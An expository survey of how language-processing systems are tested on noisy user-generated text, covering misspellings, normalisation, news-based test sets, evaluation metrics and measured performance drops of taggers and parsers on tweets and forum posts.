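# Testing language models on noisy user-generated text: misspellings, missing accents and the limits of news test sets

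## What is tested, and why news text was the standard

User-generated text is text that ordinary people publish or send without an editor, such as forum posts, tweets, reviews and chat messages. Researchers test language-processing software on it because that software was long trained on edited writing, mostly news, and made more mistakes when spelling and punctuation were looser. *RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023), a set of about 2,000 Reddit sentences for testing translation systems, includes the sentence "btw I wud prefer them rlly quick" and an edited version, "By the way, I would prefer them really quick." The edited version keeps "quick", although a strict editor would have written "quickly".

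A part-of-speech tagger labels every word as a noun, a verb, an adverb and so on. In user-generated text, it must label "wud" a verb and "rlly" an adverb, though neither is in a dictionary. Some misspellings cause more trouble because they look like a different word. *Improved Part-of-Speech Tagging for Online Conversational Text with Word Clusters* (Owoputi, O'Connor and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a tweet containing "he asked fir yo last name so he can add u on fb". The paper's tagger correctly labels "fir" a preposition. The software had grouped the words of 56 million tweets by the words that tend to appear next to them, and had put "fir" in a group with "fo", "fr" and "fer".

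A translation system has to work out what a nonstandard word means and whether the translation should be nonstandard too. Many of the systems that Bawden and Sagot examined copied unfamiliar words into the translation or left them out. Several handled "tho", which is common, but "tmro" caused more trouble. A chatbot has to answer the person rather than label or translate the text, so it must work out that somebody wants something soon. If it misreads "wud", the only sign of the mistake is an unhelpful reply.

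A modern model first passes the text through a *tokeniser*, a program that cuts it into word pieces from a fixed list. "Really" is usually one piece, while "rlly" may be split into two or three. The average number of pieces per word is the tokeniser's *fertility*.

Researchers call departures from standard written form *noise*, whether they are accidents (typos) or choices (abbreviations, or lengthened words like "sooo"). The term does not imply that the text is faulty. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) separates natural noise, which people wrote, from synthetic noise, which a program inserted into clean text. It also describes a hybrid, in which the program draws its misspellings from lists of real ones.

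*Normalisation* means rewriting non-standard text in standard form while keeping its meaning. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, asks whether "flvr" should become "flavor" or "flavour", and points out that changing "bro" to "brother" in "ya ur website suxx bro" makes a clear sentence ambiguous. Bawden and Sagot kept "lol", since people hardly ever write it out in full. Every clean version of a noisy text therefore contains an editor's decisions, and a system's score on that version depends partly on them.

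### Training sets, test sets and the random split

A system learns from a training set. A test set holds examples that the system has not seen, with the right answers attached. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how, for decades, researchers usually required only that the test set differ from the training set. They split one corpus at random and kept part of it for testing.

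A random split of this kind shows whether a system has merely memorised its examples. But the part kept back has the same source, years and house style as the rest, so the score measures how well the system does on more text of the same kind.

Testing a system on text from the same source as its training data can overstate how well it handles other text, even other news. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) trained a tagger on Wall Street Journal articles and tested it on articles from the Xinhua news agency. On a random split of the Journal articles, the tagger removed 96.2% of the errors that random guessing would make. On Xinhua it removed 92.7%, so the share of errors left over nearly doubled. The two sources were not very different. A simple classifier told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for two portions of the original corpus.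 A simpler version of the tagger scored lower than the first on the random split but higher on Xinhua, so the choice of test set also changed which system looked better.

Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gap may come from different people having labelled the two corpora. That can't explain the results on their other six tasks, and the random split overestimated performance on all six. In one task, a model had to spot swapped words in sentences from books. It made about 81% fewer errors than guessing on a random split and 45% fewer on new books.

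*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reports experiments in 19 languages on software that cuts words into meaningful parts. Random splits predicted the scores on new samples better than deliberately hard splits did. However, the new samples were also drawn at random from the same data, and a random split predicts performance on such samples very well. The experiments don't show whether it also predicts performance on text from a forum.

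### Domain, and three things that change at once

A data set's *domain* is the kind of text it contains, defined by source, topic, genre and style together. An *out-of-domain test* uses text from a different domain than the one developers trained or tuned the system on.

Not everyone uses "domain" this way. According to *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), the word typically refers to any property, other than the type of language, that makes a model transfer badly. This is nearly circular, since a change of domain then explains a bad score by definition. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes domains in terms of provenance, topic and genre. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls "domain" overloaded and prefers to speak of regions in a space with many dimensions, including dialect,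 the writer's age and others not yet identified.

Noisy text is hard to test because changing the corpus alters at least three things at once. Suppose that a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, moves from the Wall Street Journal to a forum about home networks. The topic changes, and with it the vocabulary, so a word like "router" is new to the parser even when spelled correctly. The genre also changes. Plank cites a finding that imperatives are about a hundred times as frequent in a corpus of web text as in newswire, so a parser can fail on "Restart the router" even though the sentence contains no errors. Finally, the surface form changes, meaning spelling, punctuation, capitals and accents. Only this third change is noise, but the drop in the parser's score combines the effects of all three.

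Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of web text that their developers seldom list, so it is also unclear what the test text should differ from. Bawden and Sagot warned that the training data of GPT-4, the best system in their 2023 comparison, might have included their Reddit sentences. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators of generative models should stop assuming that training and test data match, and should choose test items that are unlike anything the model has been exposed to. By that standard, forum posts were a fair out-of-domain test for a parser in 2012 but may be too similar to the training data of a chatbot in 2026.

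### How news became the default

For parsing, the standard came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which annotators marked the grammar of each sentence. Its best-known part is Wall Street Journal text from 1989. Researchers later used the same articles for tagging and several other tasks. Plank attributes this largely to historical coincidence and availability. She suggests that if the field had started in the 2010s, social media might have been the standard, and the language of headlines might have seemed unusual.

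News text was a useful standard because journalists are trained writers who follow a written norm and make fewer errors, and because a fixed corpus lets researchers compare systems across decades. Hupkes and colleagues report that the main parsing score on the Penn Treebank rose from above 80% at the end of the last century to as much as 96% in recent years. But news text came from a narrow sample of writers. Eisenstein notes that minorities made up 7.5% of American print journalists in 1989, and that women made up 37% of journalists when they were first counted in 1999. The reliance on news also shaped the field's vocabulary. According to *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020), "canonical" text typically means well-edited English newswire.

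For named entities (the names of people, places and organisations), the standard test text was Reuters news stories. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, used them for the English half of a contest, with 946 training articles from the end of August 1996 and 231 test articles from that December. The German half was even narrower, with all its training and test articles taken from a single week of one newspaper, the Frankfurter Rundschau. *Splytters* (2026), a software library for making harder test splits, still uses the English set for its experiments on names.

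WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, began in 2006 and holds a yearly translation contest. According to the wiki Machine Translate, the contest's main event was called the News task until 2022, because the texts were traditionally news articles. In 2022 the organisers wrote that translation quality had improved and that they would now test general capabilities on several domains. Bawden and Sagot (2025) note in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* that social media is one of these domains.

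### The scores

*Accuracy* is the share of items a system gets right. A tagger that mislabels only "wud" in the seven-word Reddit sentence has an accuracy of 6/7, or 86%.

Accuracy works badly for finding names, because most words are not names and a system that marks nothing would still score well. The usual measure there is *F1*. It combines precision P, the share of the system's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct answers that the system found:

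F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder use the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which contains three names. A system that finds Ekeus and Baghdad but misses the U.N. has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. Only exact matches count under their rules, so "official Ekeus" would be wrong.

The *labelled attachment score* (LAS) of a parser is the share of words for which it finds both the right governing word and the right grammatical relation. In "I would prefer them", the word "them" depends on "prefer" as its object. If a parser attaches "them" to "prefer" but labels it as the subject, that word counts as wrong. With the other three words right, the LAS is 75%.

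*BLEU* compares a machine translation with a human one, the reference. It calculates the share of the output's sequences of one, two, three and four words that also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the reference is "I would prefer them really quick" and the output is "I would like them really fast", four of six single words and two of five pairs match, but no sequence of three does. The geometric mean is therefore zero, even though most people would accept the translation. Evaluators reduce this problem by counting matches over a whole test set, but a translation still scores lower when its wording differs from the reference.

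*COMET* is a trained model that uses the source, the translation and the reference to predict how highly people would rate the translation. Its scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. On the raw Reddit sentences, GPT-4 scored 0.837 for German, and the commercial system listed as ONLINE-W scored 0.809. ONLINE-W had the higher BLEU score, but Bawden and Sagot concluded that BLEU suits this kind of test poorly because it penalizes paraphrase and informal wording.

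*Quality estimation* scores a translation against the source text, without a reference translation. This suits forum posts, which rarely come with a professional translation, but noise can make the scores less reliable too. In 2025 Bawden and Sagot compared Czech translations of "politics used to be moooorrreeee poollliitte we neeeeed a return to The Discouuurrrse". GPT-4.1 produced a good translation, all in Czech, with lengthened letters of its own, but a quality-estimation version of COMET gave it 49.6 out of 100. NLLB, a dedicated translation model, left four words in English and got 68.0, the highest score in the comparison. The scores cover the whole post, and Bawden and Sagot acknowledge that one example proves little. Still, when a score falls on noisy text, part of the fall may come from the scorer.

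*Perplexity* needs no task at all. It measures how well a language model predicts a text, piece by piece. If the tokeniser cuts the text into N pieces t₁ to t_N, and p is the probability that the model gave to each piece after seeing the ones before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options each time.

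Perplexities from different tokenisers are not comparable, because N, the number of pieces in a sentence, depends on the tokeniser. Suppose that two models predict the whole Reddit sentence equally well, each giving it a probability of 2⁻⁶⁶. If the first model's tokeniser cuts the sentence into 11 pieces, the perplexity is 2^(66/11), or 64. If the second model's tokeniser cuts it into 22 pieces, the perplexity is 2^(66/22), or 8, which wrongly makes the second model look eight times better.

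*Bits per character* solves this by dividing by something that no tokeniser can change, the number of characters C:

bits per character = −(1/C) × log₂ p(text)

The sentence has 33 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so both models score 66/33 = 2. Dividing by the number of words would also work for clean text, but writers of noisy text sometimes run words together ("aswell") or split them.

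Bits per character can still mislead when a noisy text is compared with its edited version. The edited Reddit sentence has 45 characters. A model that needed 66 bits for each version would score 2 bits per character on the noisy one and about 1.5 on the edited one, only because the edited one is longer. For such pairs, it is safer to compare the total number of bits.

### Five ways to study noise

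Researchers have studied the effect of noise in five ways. Corpus counts use no model and measure how often each kind of departure occurs in a given source. Tests across corpora, such as training on news and testing on tweets, measure the full drop in performance that a user would see, but they don't separate the effects of topic, genre and surface form. Experiments that add errors to clean text keep topic and genre fixed, so they isolate the effect of the errors, but they cover only errors that the program can generate. Comparisons of raw with corrected text are *paired tests*, in which the same items appear in a noisy and a clean version. They isolate the effect of noise that people really produced, although the results depend partly on the editor's decisions. Comparisons of tokenisers and training data keep the test text fixed and vary the model, which can show what makes a model robust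 if the models are otherwise alike.

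## What user-generated text contains

Researchers who count departures from the standard have not agreed on a list of categories. Sperduti and Moreo describe one scheme with three categories and another with 14. Van der Goot, van Noord and van Noord (2018) proposed the longer one in *A Taxonomy for In-depth Evaluation of Normalization for User Generated Content*. They normalise one example tweet, "nt havin friens was the bestest", to "not having friends was the best", which corrects three words but also replaces "bestest", which the writer presumably meant. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, use eight categories and admit that they overlap, since an error in capitals is also a spelling error.

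The kinds shown here include most of what these schemes cover. The examples come mainly from Eisenstein and from *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018), a set of Reddit comments with professional translations.

| Kind | Example | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Typing slip | actualy, worng | actually, wrong |
| Phonetic spelling | dats, neva | that's, never |
| Abbreviation | ppl, tbh | people, to be honest |
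| Lengthening | coooolllllll | cool |
| Casing | hARD, reddit | hard, Reddit |
| Punctuation and spacing | great. job. and. | great job and |
| Dropped word | j'aime pas (French) | je n'aime pas |
| Inflection error | a tons of | a ton of |

Writers of languages with accents also leave those out.

It can be hard to tell whether a nonstandard form is accidental or deliberate. "Goin" may be a missed key or a rendering of how the writer speaks, and a lower-case "reddit" may come from haste or habit. Sperduti and Moreo explain that linguists also distinguish an "error", which comes from not knowing the rule, from a "mistake", which comes from tiredness or carelessness. "Recieve" could be either. Annotators who correct a corpus see only the written word, so their error rates don't separate these causes.

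According to Sperduti and Moreo, Nguyen and Grieve (2020) tested methods that represent each word by the words that appear around it, and linked the methods' success on forms like "goooood" to the writer's intention. People lengthen words in fairly predictable places, mostly to stress an opinion, so a model can learn what the lengthening means. Accidental misspellings are scattered, which makes them harder to learn.

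### From tweets to Wikipedia

Baldwin, Cook and colleagues (2013) made the broadest early count in *How Noisy Social Media Text, How Diffrnt Social Media Sources?* They compared tweets, YouTube comments, forum posts, blogs and Wikipedia with the written part of the British National Corpus, a collection of mostly edited British texts. They collected the tweets on two days five months apart to see whether the language of Twitter had changed.

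Language identification software labelled only 41% of the first set of tweets and 44% of the second as English. Japanese was the second most common language. Baldwin and colleagues kept the English documents, removed web addresses, usernames and most hashtags, and drew five million words from each source.

They then measured sentence length and the share of words missing from a spelling checker's dictionary. They also ran 4,000 sentences from each source through the English Resource Grammar, a hand-written grammar designed to analyse grammatical sentences and reject ungrammatical ones.

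A sentence can fail that test even if the writer made no mistake. The grammar may lack a construction the sentence uses, or the software may have joined two sentences into one. One of the researchers therefore read 100 rejected sentences from each source and classified the causes. The last column below is the share of all sentences that were rejected, multiplied by the share of the sampled rejections that were actually ungrammatical.

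| Source | Words per sentence | Words not in dictionary | Sentences rejected | Rejected and really ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (first set) | 9.2 | 24.6% | 37.4% | about 12% |
| YouTube comments | 10.5 | 19.8% | 31.9% | about 10% |
| Forum posts | 14.2 | 18.1% | 35.6% | about 13% |
| Blogs | 18.5 | 20.6% | 35.3% | about 4% |
| Wikipedia | 21.9 | 19.0% | 26.2% | about 2% |
| British National Corpus | 19.8 | 16.9% | 23.2% | about 1% |

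The number of unknown words is a poor measure of how much misspelling a text contains. Wikipedia has slightly more unknown words than forum posts do, because most of those in Wikipedia and the British National Corpus are names. Baldwin and colleagues also ran the text through a list that replaces common social media spellings, such as "ur", with standard ones. This lowered the share of unknown words in tweets by only about two percentage points, to 22.5%, and made almost no difference in the British National Corpus.

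Baldwin and colleagues concluded that social media text is less grammatical than edited text but that the gap is relatively small. The rejection rates, 37% for tweets and 23% for the British National Corpus, support this, but the last column puts the gap at roughly twelve to one. That column is rough because it depends on one person's reading of 100 sentences per source and misses ungrammatical sentences that the grammar accepted. Still, more than half of the rejected sentences from the two edited sources failed because of gaps in the grammar, so the rejection rates make edited text look worse than it is. The correction improves the figure for blogs most. The grammar rejected their sentences about as often as those from forums, but often because of bullet points, web markup or constructions it lacked.

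To see how similar the sources were, Baldwin and colleagues trained simple language models on each and measured their perplexity on all the others. The results ordered the sources from tweets through comments, forums, blogs and the British National Corpus to Wikipedia. A comparison of the 500 most frequent words gave the same order, with higher scores for greater differences. The two sets of tweets, collected five months apart, scored only 4 against each other, so Twitter had changed very little in that time. The first set scored 64 against YouTube comments, 116 against blogs and 348 against Wikipedia. Forum posts were in the middle, and Baldwin and colleagues recommended them as training data for anyone who could use only one source.

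Distance along this line reflects differences in topic and genre as well as noise. In Eisenstein's own counts, 64% of the pairs of neighbouring words in a sample of tweets did not occur in the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, but neither did 56% of the pairs in *Infinite Jest*, a published novel by David Foster Wallace. Much of the distance between tweets and the standard training corpus therefore comes from how narrow financial news is.

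### Error rates and what they count

Published error rates for user-generated text range from about 1% of words to almost half. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers counted and how they picked the text.

| Text | Rate per 100 words | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| English news, translation test set of 2014 | 0.21 | Spelling errors found by a checker |
| English Reddit comments (MTNT) | 2.18 | Spelling errors found by a checker |
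| English tweets (MultiLexNorm) | 6.90 | Words that annotators changed, ignoring capitals |
| Spanish tweets (MultiLexNorm) | 7.69 | Words that annotators changed, ignoring capitals |
| German tweets (MultiLexNorm) | 17.96 | Words that annotators changed, including capitals |
| Czech pupils' essays | 5.8 | Corrections of any kind |
| Czech web discussions | 15.6 | Corrections of any kind |
| Czech essays by second-language learners | 22.1 | Corrections of any kind |

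Michel and Neubig obtained the two lowest figures with Grammarly, a commercial writing checker. They counted grammar errors separately and found 0.56 per 100 words on Reddit and 0.19 in news. Their French spelling error figures are much higher, at 4.6 on Reddit and 2.8 in news, but these came from Microsoft Word, which seems to have counted names as errors.

*MultiLexNorm* (van der Goot, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of normalised social media text in 12 languages and language pairs. Its figures include abbreviations such as "ppl", even though the writer spelled them as intended. They exclude laughter such as "hahaha", abbreviated phrases such as "lol", and missing words.

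Published figures for the German rate differ. MultiLexNorm's own table gives 17.96%, and *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024), which used three of these data sets, gives 8.9%. This may be a copying mistake, because MultiLexNorm's table gives 8.89% for Croatian, and the 2024 paper's rates for English (6.9%) and Spanish (7.7%) match the table. The German rate in the table is high partly because German capitalises every noun and the German annotators corrected capitals, while the English and Spanish data ignore them.

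The Czech figures are token edit rates, the share of words that a correction would change. They cover more kinds of error than the other figures, including punctuation, word order and grammar as well as spelling. Náplava and colleagues took them from corpora built for training grammar checkers. The texts are all in the same language and have similar annotation, so comparing them is fairer than most comparisons. People in web discussions departed from standard Czech almost three times as often as pupils writing essays, but less often than adults and others who were still learning the language. Some people in web discussions leave out accents on purpose, so their higher rate doesn't show that they know less Czech than schoolchildren.

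The number of errors in a text depends on how they are counted. In the MultiLexNorm tweet "u hve to let ppl decide what dey want to do", annotators changed four of the eleven words (36%). A corrector working to the broader rules would also add a full stop at the end. Someone counting only typing slips might find just one, "hve".

The choice of text affects these rates even more. Michel and Neubig kept only comments that contained at least one word absent from a large clean corpus and at least one line to which a language model trained on that corpus assigned a very low probability. They then removed the most extreme cases. For the English part of MultiLexNorm, the collectors discarded tweets with fewer than two words outside a dictionary, and for the German part they kept only tweets in which an annotator had found a spelling deviation. Because of this filtering, none of these rates describes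 an average post.

Van der Goot and colleagues also used two collections of English tweets with grammatical annotation. Annotators had normalised 1.04% of the words in one and 31.33% in the other, whose compilers had looked for tweets that needed normalising. Rates in other languages also vary widely. Buaphet and colleagues report 4.72% for Thai tweets and 47.47% for Indonesian Instagram comments, a gap that may be due as much to selection and annotation rules as to the languages.

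Annotators also disagree about which words need changing. Van der Goot and colleagues collected earlier measurements of agreement between two people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For English, agreement was 0.89 in one study and only 0.59 in another.

### Ten misspelled words

Rello and Baeza-Yates (2012), in *Social Media Is NOT that Bad!*, used a different kind of count, which suggested that social media was cleaner than people assumed. They chose ten frequent misspellings, including "becuase", "alwasy", "enoguh" and "remenber", and used a search engine to count the pages on each of 25 social media sites that contained each misspelling and the pages that contained the correct word. A site's score is the first count divided by the second, averaged over the ten words. A score of 0.1% means that, on average, there is one page with the misspelling for every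 thousand with the correct form.

English social media scored 0.164% in 2012, worse than the 0.107% for the web as a whole. The paper states this in its conclusion, despite its title. In Spanish the order was reversed, with 0.095% for social media and 0.147% for the web. The more optimistic reading came partly from comparisons with addresses ending in ".com", which scored 1.002%, and CNN's website, which scored 0.595%. Baldwin and colleagues summarized the paper as finding that social media is on average cleaner than many other websites and is getting cleaner, which is true of those comparisons.

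The trend over time is weaker than it looks. The social media average had improved from 0.220% in 2011, but Twitter's score had risen from 0.068% to 0.154% and Facebook's from 0.309% to 0.479%. The score for ".com" had risen about twentyfold in a year, which is hard to explain by changes in how people spell. Search engines estimate their page counts, and those estimates may have changed.

The 2012 paper also gives a different score for the web than its predecessor did for the same year. Baeza-Yates and Rello (2011), in *How Bad Do You Spell?*, reported 0.099%, while the 2012 paper lists 0.047%, with the same range. Misspelling on the web more than doubled in a year if the 0.047% figure is correct, but hardly changed if the 0.099% figure is.

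One kind of error rate counts pages containing a particular misspelling and the other counts words, so the percentages can be compared only through their ratios to edited news. On the ten words, social media's rate was about 18 times that of the New York Times (0.009%), and the Reddit comments in MTNT had about ten times as many spelling errors as the news test set. Social media therefore has far more misspellings than edited news, and it compares well only with the rest of the web, much of which is also unedited.

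The ten words are also all accidental errors, which are only one part of what makes social media text unusual. The tweet about letting "ppl" decide would get a perfect score because it contains none of the ten. Typing slips can be rare on a site where non-standard words are common, so Rello and Baeza-Yates's result is compatible with the much higher rates in MultiLexNorm. Their result is evidence that social media users make fewer slips than their reputation suggests, but it is little help in judging how hard their writing is for a system trained on news.

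### Deliberate "bad language"

Eisenstein argued that researchers had put a lot of effort into coping with "bad language" and very little into asking why people write that way. He tested two popular explanations for it.

Low literacy does not seem to explain why people use non-standard words. Eisenstein cites Drouin and Davis (2009), who found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who used such words in text messages and people who didn't. He also cites Tagliamonte and Denis (2008), who found that students mixed formal and informal styles in instant messages in a way that requires command of both. These studies are good evidence about forms like "u" and "ppl", but weaker evidence about misspellings like "recieve", which people of every level of literacy produce unintentionally.

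Twitter's length limit, the other possible explanation, doesn't seem to be the direct cause. Tweets could then have only 140 characters, so if people wrote "ur" to save space, short forms should be most common in tweets close to the limit. Eisenstein checked a million English tweets and found the opposite. Tweets with "bout" averaged 75 characters, compared with 89 for tweets with "about". The same pattern held for "ur" and "your", "kno" and "know", "goin" and "going", and "wit" and "with". Eisenstein acknowledges that the limit might still have had an indirect effect, by getting people into the habit of shortening.

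Eisenstein found more support for social explanations. "Lol" often has little to do with laughter. In "yea she dnt like me lol" it softens the statement, much as a tone of voice would. Some forms belong to particular places or groups, such as "hella", or represent a way of speaking, such as "finna" for "fixing to". People use them to show who they are and whom they are talking to. The basketball player Shaquille O'Neal tweeted "dats why pluto is pluto it can neva b a star". O'Neal could presumably have written this in standard English, but Eisenstein points out that it would then have sounded like a lecture.

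Devices also affect how people write. Eisenstein cites research showing that tweets from iPhones contained more contractions than tweets from BlackBerrys, and that people typing in a web browser were more likely to drop vowels. A form can therefore fall somewhere between an accident and a choice if the phone makes it the easiest one to type.

The term "noise" fits the noisy-channel model, an old method of spelling correction in which software treats the text as a standard sentence that was damaged on its way to the reader and tries to recover the original. This is a reasonable description of "becuase", since the writer intended "because" and would accept the correction. But "neva" may have no standard original. A system that changes it to "never" keeps the literal meaning but discards the voice the writer gave the message.

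Eisenstein also objects on political grounds that software that works best on standard forms favours the people who already use them and pressures everyone else to write the same way. He extends this criticism to researchers who adapt their tools to social media as if it were a single domain. A tool adapted to the typical tweet may improve the average score but still fail on the forms that smaller groups prefer.

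## Models trained on news and tested on web text

The oldest way to measure the effect of user-generated text is to train a system on news, test it on more news and on web text, and compare the scores. By 2013 researchers had done this for several standard tasks, and Eisenstein collected the results. The Stanford tagger, a widely used part-of-speech tagger, fell from 97% accuracy on the Wall Street Journal to 85% on Twitter. The Stanford entity recogniser, which finds names, fell from an F1 of 86% on Reuters news to 44% on tweets. Four parsers scored at least ten points lower on web text than on news.

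These systems predate large language models, so the figures are of historical interest. They still need checking, because the two figures in each of the first two pairs aren't directly comparable. For systems trained only on news, performance fell more than Eisenstein's figures suggest.

### Tagging tweets

The 85% comes from Gimpel, Schneider and colleagues (2011), in *Part-of-Speech Tagging for Twitter*. Their test set had 500 tweets with 7,124 words, counting punctuation marks. The news-trained Stanford tagger did not use the 25 labels they had designed for Twitter, which included ones for hashtags and emoticons, so they retrained it on 1,000 of their own tweets. The retrained version labelled 85.85% of the words correctly. For comparison, an annotator who labelled 72 tweets from scratch matched the corrected labels for 92.2% of the words.

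Three other studies tested taggers trained only on news. In *Named Entity Recognition in Tweets* (2011), Ritter, Clark and colleagues labelled 800 random tweets. In *#hardtoparse* (2011), Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues used 269 sentences from tweets about politics, business, sport and similar themes. In *Twitter Part-of-Speech Tagging for All* (2013), Derczynski, Ritter and colleagues ran the Stanford tagger on part of Ritter's 2011 collection and on Foster's sentences.

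| Study | Tagger | Test text | Accuracy on news | Accuracy on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritter and colleagues | Stanford | 800 random tweets | 97% | 80.1% |
| Foster and colleagues | SVMTool | 269 sentences on set themes | 96.3% | 84.1% |
| Derczynski and colleagues | Stanford | Part of the random tweets | 97.3% | 73.4% |
| Derczynski and colleagues | Stanford | The sentences on set themes | 97.3% | 83.3% |

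The same tagger scored ten points higher on the themed tweets than on the other set, which Derczynski and colleagues attributed to better grammar and fewer spelling errors. Scoring methods also affect the results. Ritter and colleagues used simple rules to label hashtags, usernames and links correctly for every tagger. Derczynski and colleagues gave the news-trained taggers no such help, which they acknowledged was somewhat unfair because the test contained labels those taggers had never seen.

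Accuracy per word can make a tagger sound more useful than it is, because one wrong label can spoil the analysis of a whole sentence. If a tagger gets each word right with probability a, and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels all n words of a sentence correctly is aⁿ. For a sentence of 20 words:

- at 97% accuracy, 0.97²⁰ = 0.54, so 54% of sentences have no error
- at 85% accuracy, 0.85²⁰ = 0.04, so 4% of sentences have no error

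A fall of 12 points per word would thus turn a tagger that gets most sentences entirely right into one that almost never does.

Real errors are not independent. Nonstandard spelling is concentrated in some messages, while others read like news. Taggers also use neighbouring words and their labels as clues, so one mistake makes another more likely. SVMTool got all three words wrong in the tweet "i heart beltran", in which a baseball fan declares love for a player. Because errors cluster in this way, the formula underestimates how many sentences have no errors.

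Derczynski and colleagues found that the Stanford tagger got every word right in 56.8% of the news sentences, 1.7% of the random tweets and 22.2% of the themed sentences. The themed sentences average 11 words, so the formula predicts only 13% for them. Clustered errors would explain the difference, but the result doesn't prove that errors cluster, because variation in sentence length would explain it too. If half of the sentences had 5 words and half had 17, independent errors would leave 40% of the short ones and 4% of the long ones entirely correct, or 22% overall.

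### Finding names

The entity recogniser's scores of 86% and 44% come from tests with different rules. The 86% comes from Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's test set of 3,684 sentences from Reuters stories, where a system must find each name and classify it as a person, a place, an organisation or something else. The 44% comes from Ritter and colleagues' collection of 2,400 tweets and covers only finding where each name begins and ends. When Ritter and colleagues also required the right type, for people, places and organisations, the Stanford recogniser's F1 was 29%. The two tests still differ in their lists of types, but the fall from 86% to 29% is a fairer summary than the fall from 86% to 44%.

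The recogniser missed more names than it marked wrongly, with 62% precision and 35% recall on name boundaries. One tweet began "Yess! Yess! Its official Nintendo announced today" and later mentioned the "Nintendo 3DS" and "north America". The recogniser marked each "Yess" as an organisation and the first "Nintendo" as a place. It also left "3DS" out of the product's name and "north" out of the continent's.

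Some of these mistakes have little to do with spelling. Ritter and colleagues' annotators also marked products, bands, films and television shows, which are common on Twitter. About 30% of the names in their tweets appeared in none of the large lists they took from Freebase, a public database, because the names were too new, misspelled or abbreviated. One was "KKTNY", short for the television show *Kourtney & Kim Take New York*. Ritter and colleagues built a system for Twitter, trained partly on labelled tweets, that doubled the F1 for the three types to 59%, which was still far below the news score.

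### Parsing tweets and forum posts

Foster and colleagues trained Malt, a widely used parser, on the Wall Street Journal. Its labelled attachment score (LAS) fell from 87.98% on other articles from the same newspaper to 67.33% on 269 sentences from tweets.

Malt relies on a tagger to label parts of speech, and the tagger also made mistakes. To see how much these mattered, Foster and colleagues gave Malt the correct labels instead. Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison in a second paper, *From News to Comment*, with 258 sentences from a BBC football forum.

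| Labels given to Malt | LAS on news | LAS on forum posts | LAS on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the automatic tagger | 88.0% | 76.1% | 67.3% |
| Correct labels | 90.0% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| Gain from correct labels | 2.0 points | 4.3 points | 11.0 points |

Correct labels raised parsing scores by 11 points on tweets and 2 on news, so tagging errors account for about 9 of the 20.65 points that separate the two, or a little under half. On the forum posts, tagging errors account for only about 2 of 12 points, and most of the loss came from the parsing itself.

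The second paper also tested three other parsers. All four lost 9 to 13 points on the forum posts and 20 to 22 on the tweets, although the tweets had shorter sentences (11 words on average, compared with 18), which are normally easier to parse. The parsers ranked in the same order on all three kinds of text. Additional training on automatically parsed web text raised Malt's score by 8.8 points on forum posts and 5.6 on tweets, so most of the loss on tweets remained.

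These scores may overstate how well the parsers would work in practice. Foster and colleagues split the tweets into sentences by hand, but a working system has to do this itself, often without reliable full stops or capitals. On the other hand, they replaced every username with the word "Username", and the tagger mislabelled 19 of the 43 occurrences. Because the researchers introduced that word themselves, those errors are weak evidence about how people write on Twitter.

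### The 2012 parsing contest

A contest the following year tested far more systems on far more text. *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* (Petrov and McDonald, 2012) describes a new corpus, the Google Web Treebank, with five kinds of text: questions and answers from Yahoo! Answers, emails, newsgroup posts, reviews of local businesses, and blogs. Participants could train their parsers on 30,060 labelled Wall Street Journal sentences and a large amount of unlabelled web text, and could check their progress on the emails and blogs. The final test used 1,744 sentences from Yahoo! Answers, 1,195 from newsgroups and 1,906 from reviews, with 1,640 Wall Street Journal sentences for comparison.

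Eleven institutions entered 20 systems. Eight were constituency parsers, which group the words of a sentence into nested phrases, and twelve were dependency parsers, which link each word to the word that governs it. The best scores on the web text were between 80 and 84%, while good parsers exceeded 90% on news. The table shows the LAS of three dependency parsers, the last of which is a baseline that the organisers trained on news alone.

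| Parser | Answers | Newsgroups | Reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCU-Paris13, best on web text | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |
| HIT-Baseline, best on news | 80.8% | 85.3% | 81.6% | 91.9% |
| Organisers' baseline | 76.6% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 89.4% |

On average, DCU-Paris13 beat the organisers' baseline by 4.7 points on web text but by only 0.3 points on news. A developer who looked only at the news score would have missed nearly all of the improvement on web text.

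Petrov and McDonald found that parsers that did better on news generally did better on web text too, but that the news ranking was not a reliable guide to the web ranking. DCU-Paris13 came first on web text but only seventh of twelve on news. The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.76 between news and web text across the twelve parsers, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Without DCU-Paris13, the correlation rises to 0.88.

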